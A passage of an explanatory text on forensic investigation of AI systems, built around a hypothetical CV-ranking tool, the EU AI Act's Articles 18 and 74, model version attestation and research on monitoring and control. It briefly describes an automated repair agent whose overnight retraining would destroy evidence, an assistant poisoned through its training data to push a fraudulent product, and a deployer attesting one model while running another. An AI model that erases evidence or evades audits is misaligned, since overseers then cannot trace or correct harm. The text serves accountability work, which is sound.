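The Mechanic could also destroy evidence. If it corrects 500 labels overnight and retrains the ranking tool, an investigator may never learn why the tool rejected someone the day before. To preserve the evidence, it would have to store the old data, model and documentation before every repair and register their cryptographic hashes.

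### Reconstructing an incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, ask what investigators can establish after an AI system has caused harm. By grey-box access they mean access to the records of a system in use, such as logs and prompts, and not to the model's internal values. Suppose the ranking tool rejected every applicant with a foreign diploma for one week in May. On their account, the possibilities would be roughly these:

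| Access | Evidence | What an investigator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | CVs, scores, dates and the version number that the provider reports | The tool treated foreign diplomas worse, for unknown reasons |
| Grey-box | Also logs, prompts, settings and the collection of profiles | Whether a changed prompt or profile could have caused it |
| White-box | Also the parameters, training data and training records | Whether mislabelled CVs in the last retraining probably caused it |

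Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the differences with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The financial firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's collection doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. An outside regulator can show only that the assistant behaved badly, and by then the company has updated the model. Even with full access, the available methods give indications rather than proof, especially for large models.

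Investigators should first secure the evidence that disappears fastest. The contents of a chip's memory may be gone before the next request, and the exact text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Document collections change over days or weeks, while parameters and training data can last for years. The longest-lasting evidence often explains the most about the cause, but it usually stays with the company that made the model.

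Article 74 helps regulators considerably. An authority that starts with only complaints can use it to demand the documentation and data, which give it much of what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call white-box access. But it can't demand a reliable record of which version produced which answer. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. The Act requires logs but doesn't define such a link. Without it, an authority may spend months examining a model that never ranked the applicants in question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's procedure is also a first draft that nobody has yet evaluated on a range of real investigations.

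### Trust, secrecy and cooperation

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues consider this a severe problem for agreements between rival states, because a government could pressure a manufacturer to build in a hidden weakness. A small recruitment software firm has no such influence over Nvidia or Intel, so ordinary security flaws and physical access to the machine are more realistic concerns for an authority investigating the ranking tool.

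Trade secrets are a weaker objection to these checks than providers tend to suggest. A properly made fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a data set, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals only the result. Authorities that receive the actual data are legally required to keep it confidential. Computing on encrypted data would also keep it secret, but Forough and colleagues say such methods are 100 to 10,000 times slower, so a ranking that takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

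Records, inspections and cryptographic proofs all need the provider's cooperation before anything has gone wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings assume a cooperative deployer, and the paper found no method adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A company that wants to mislead an auditor might attest one model and run another. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

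A fingerprint made in 2031 can't prove what existed in 2028, so a customer or legislator has to require one in advance. An employer could do this in the purchase contract for the ranking tool, at almost no cost to the provider. Without a fingerprint, an authority has to draw conclusions from what is missing. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. The AI Act partly takes the second approach. A provider that has destroyed its technical documentation breaks Article 18, whatever the documentation contained, but one that has deleted only the training data does not, even if the data were the only evidence that could have settled the case.
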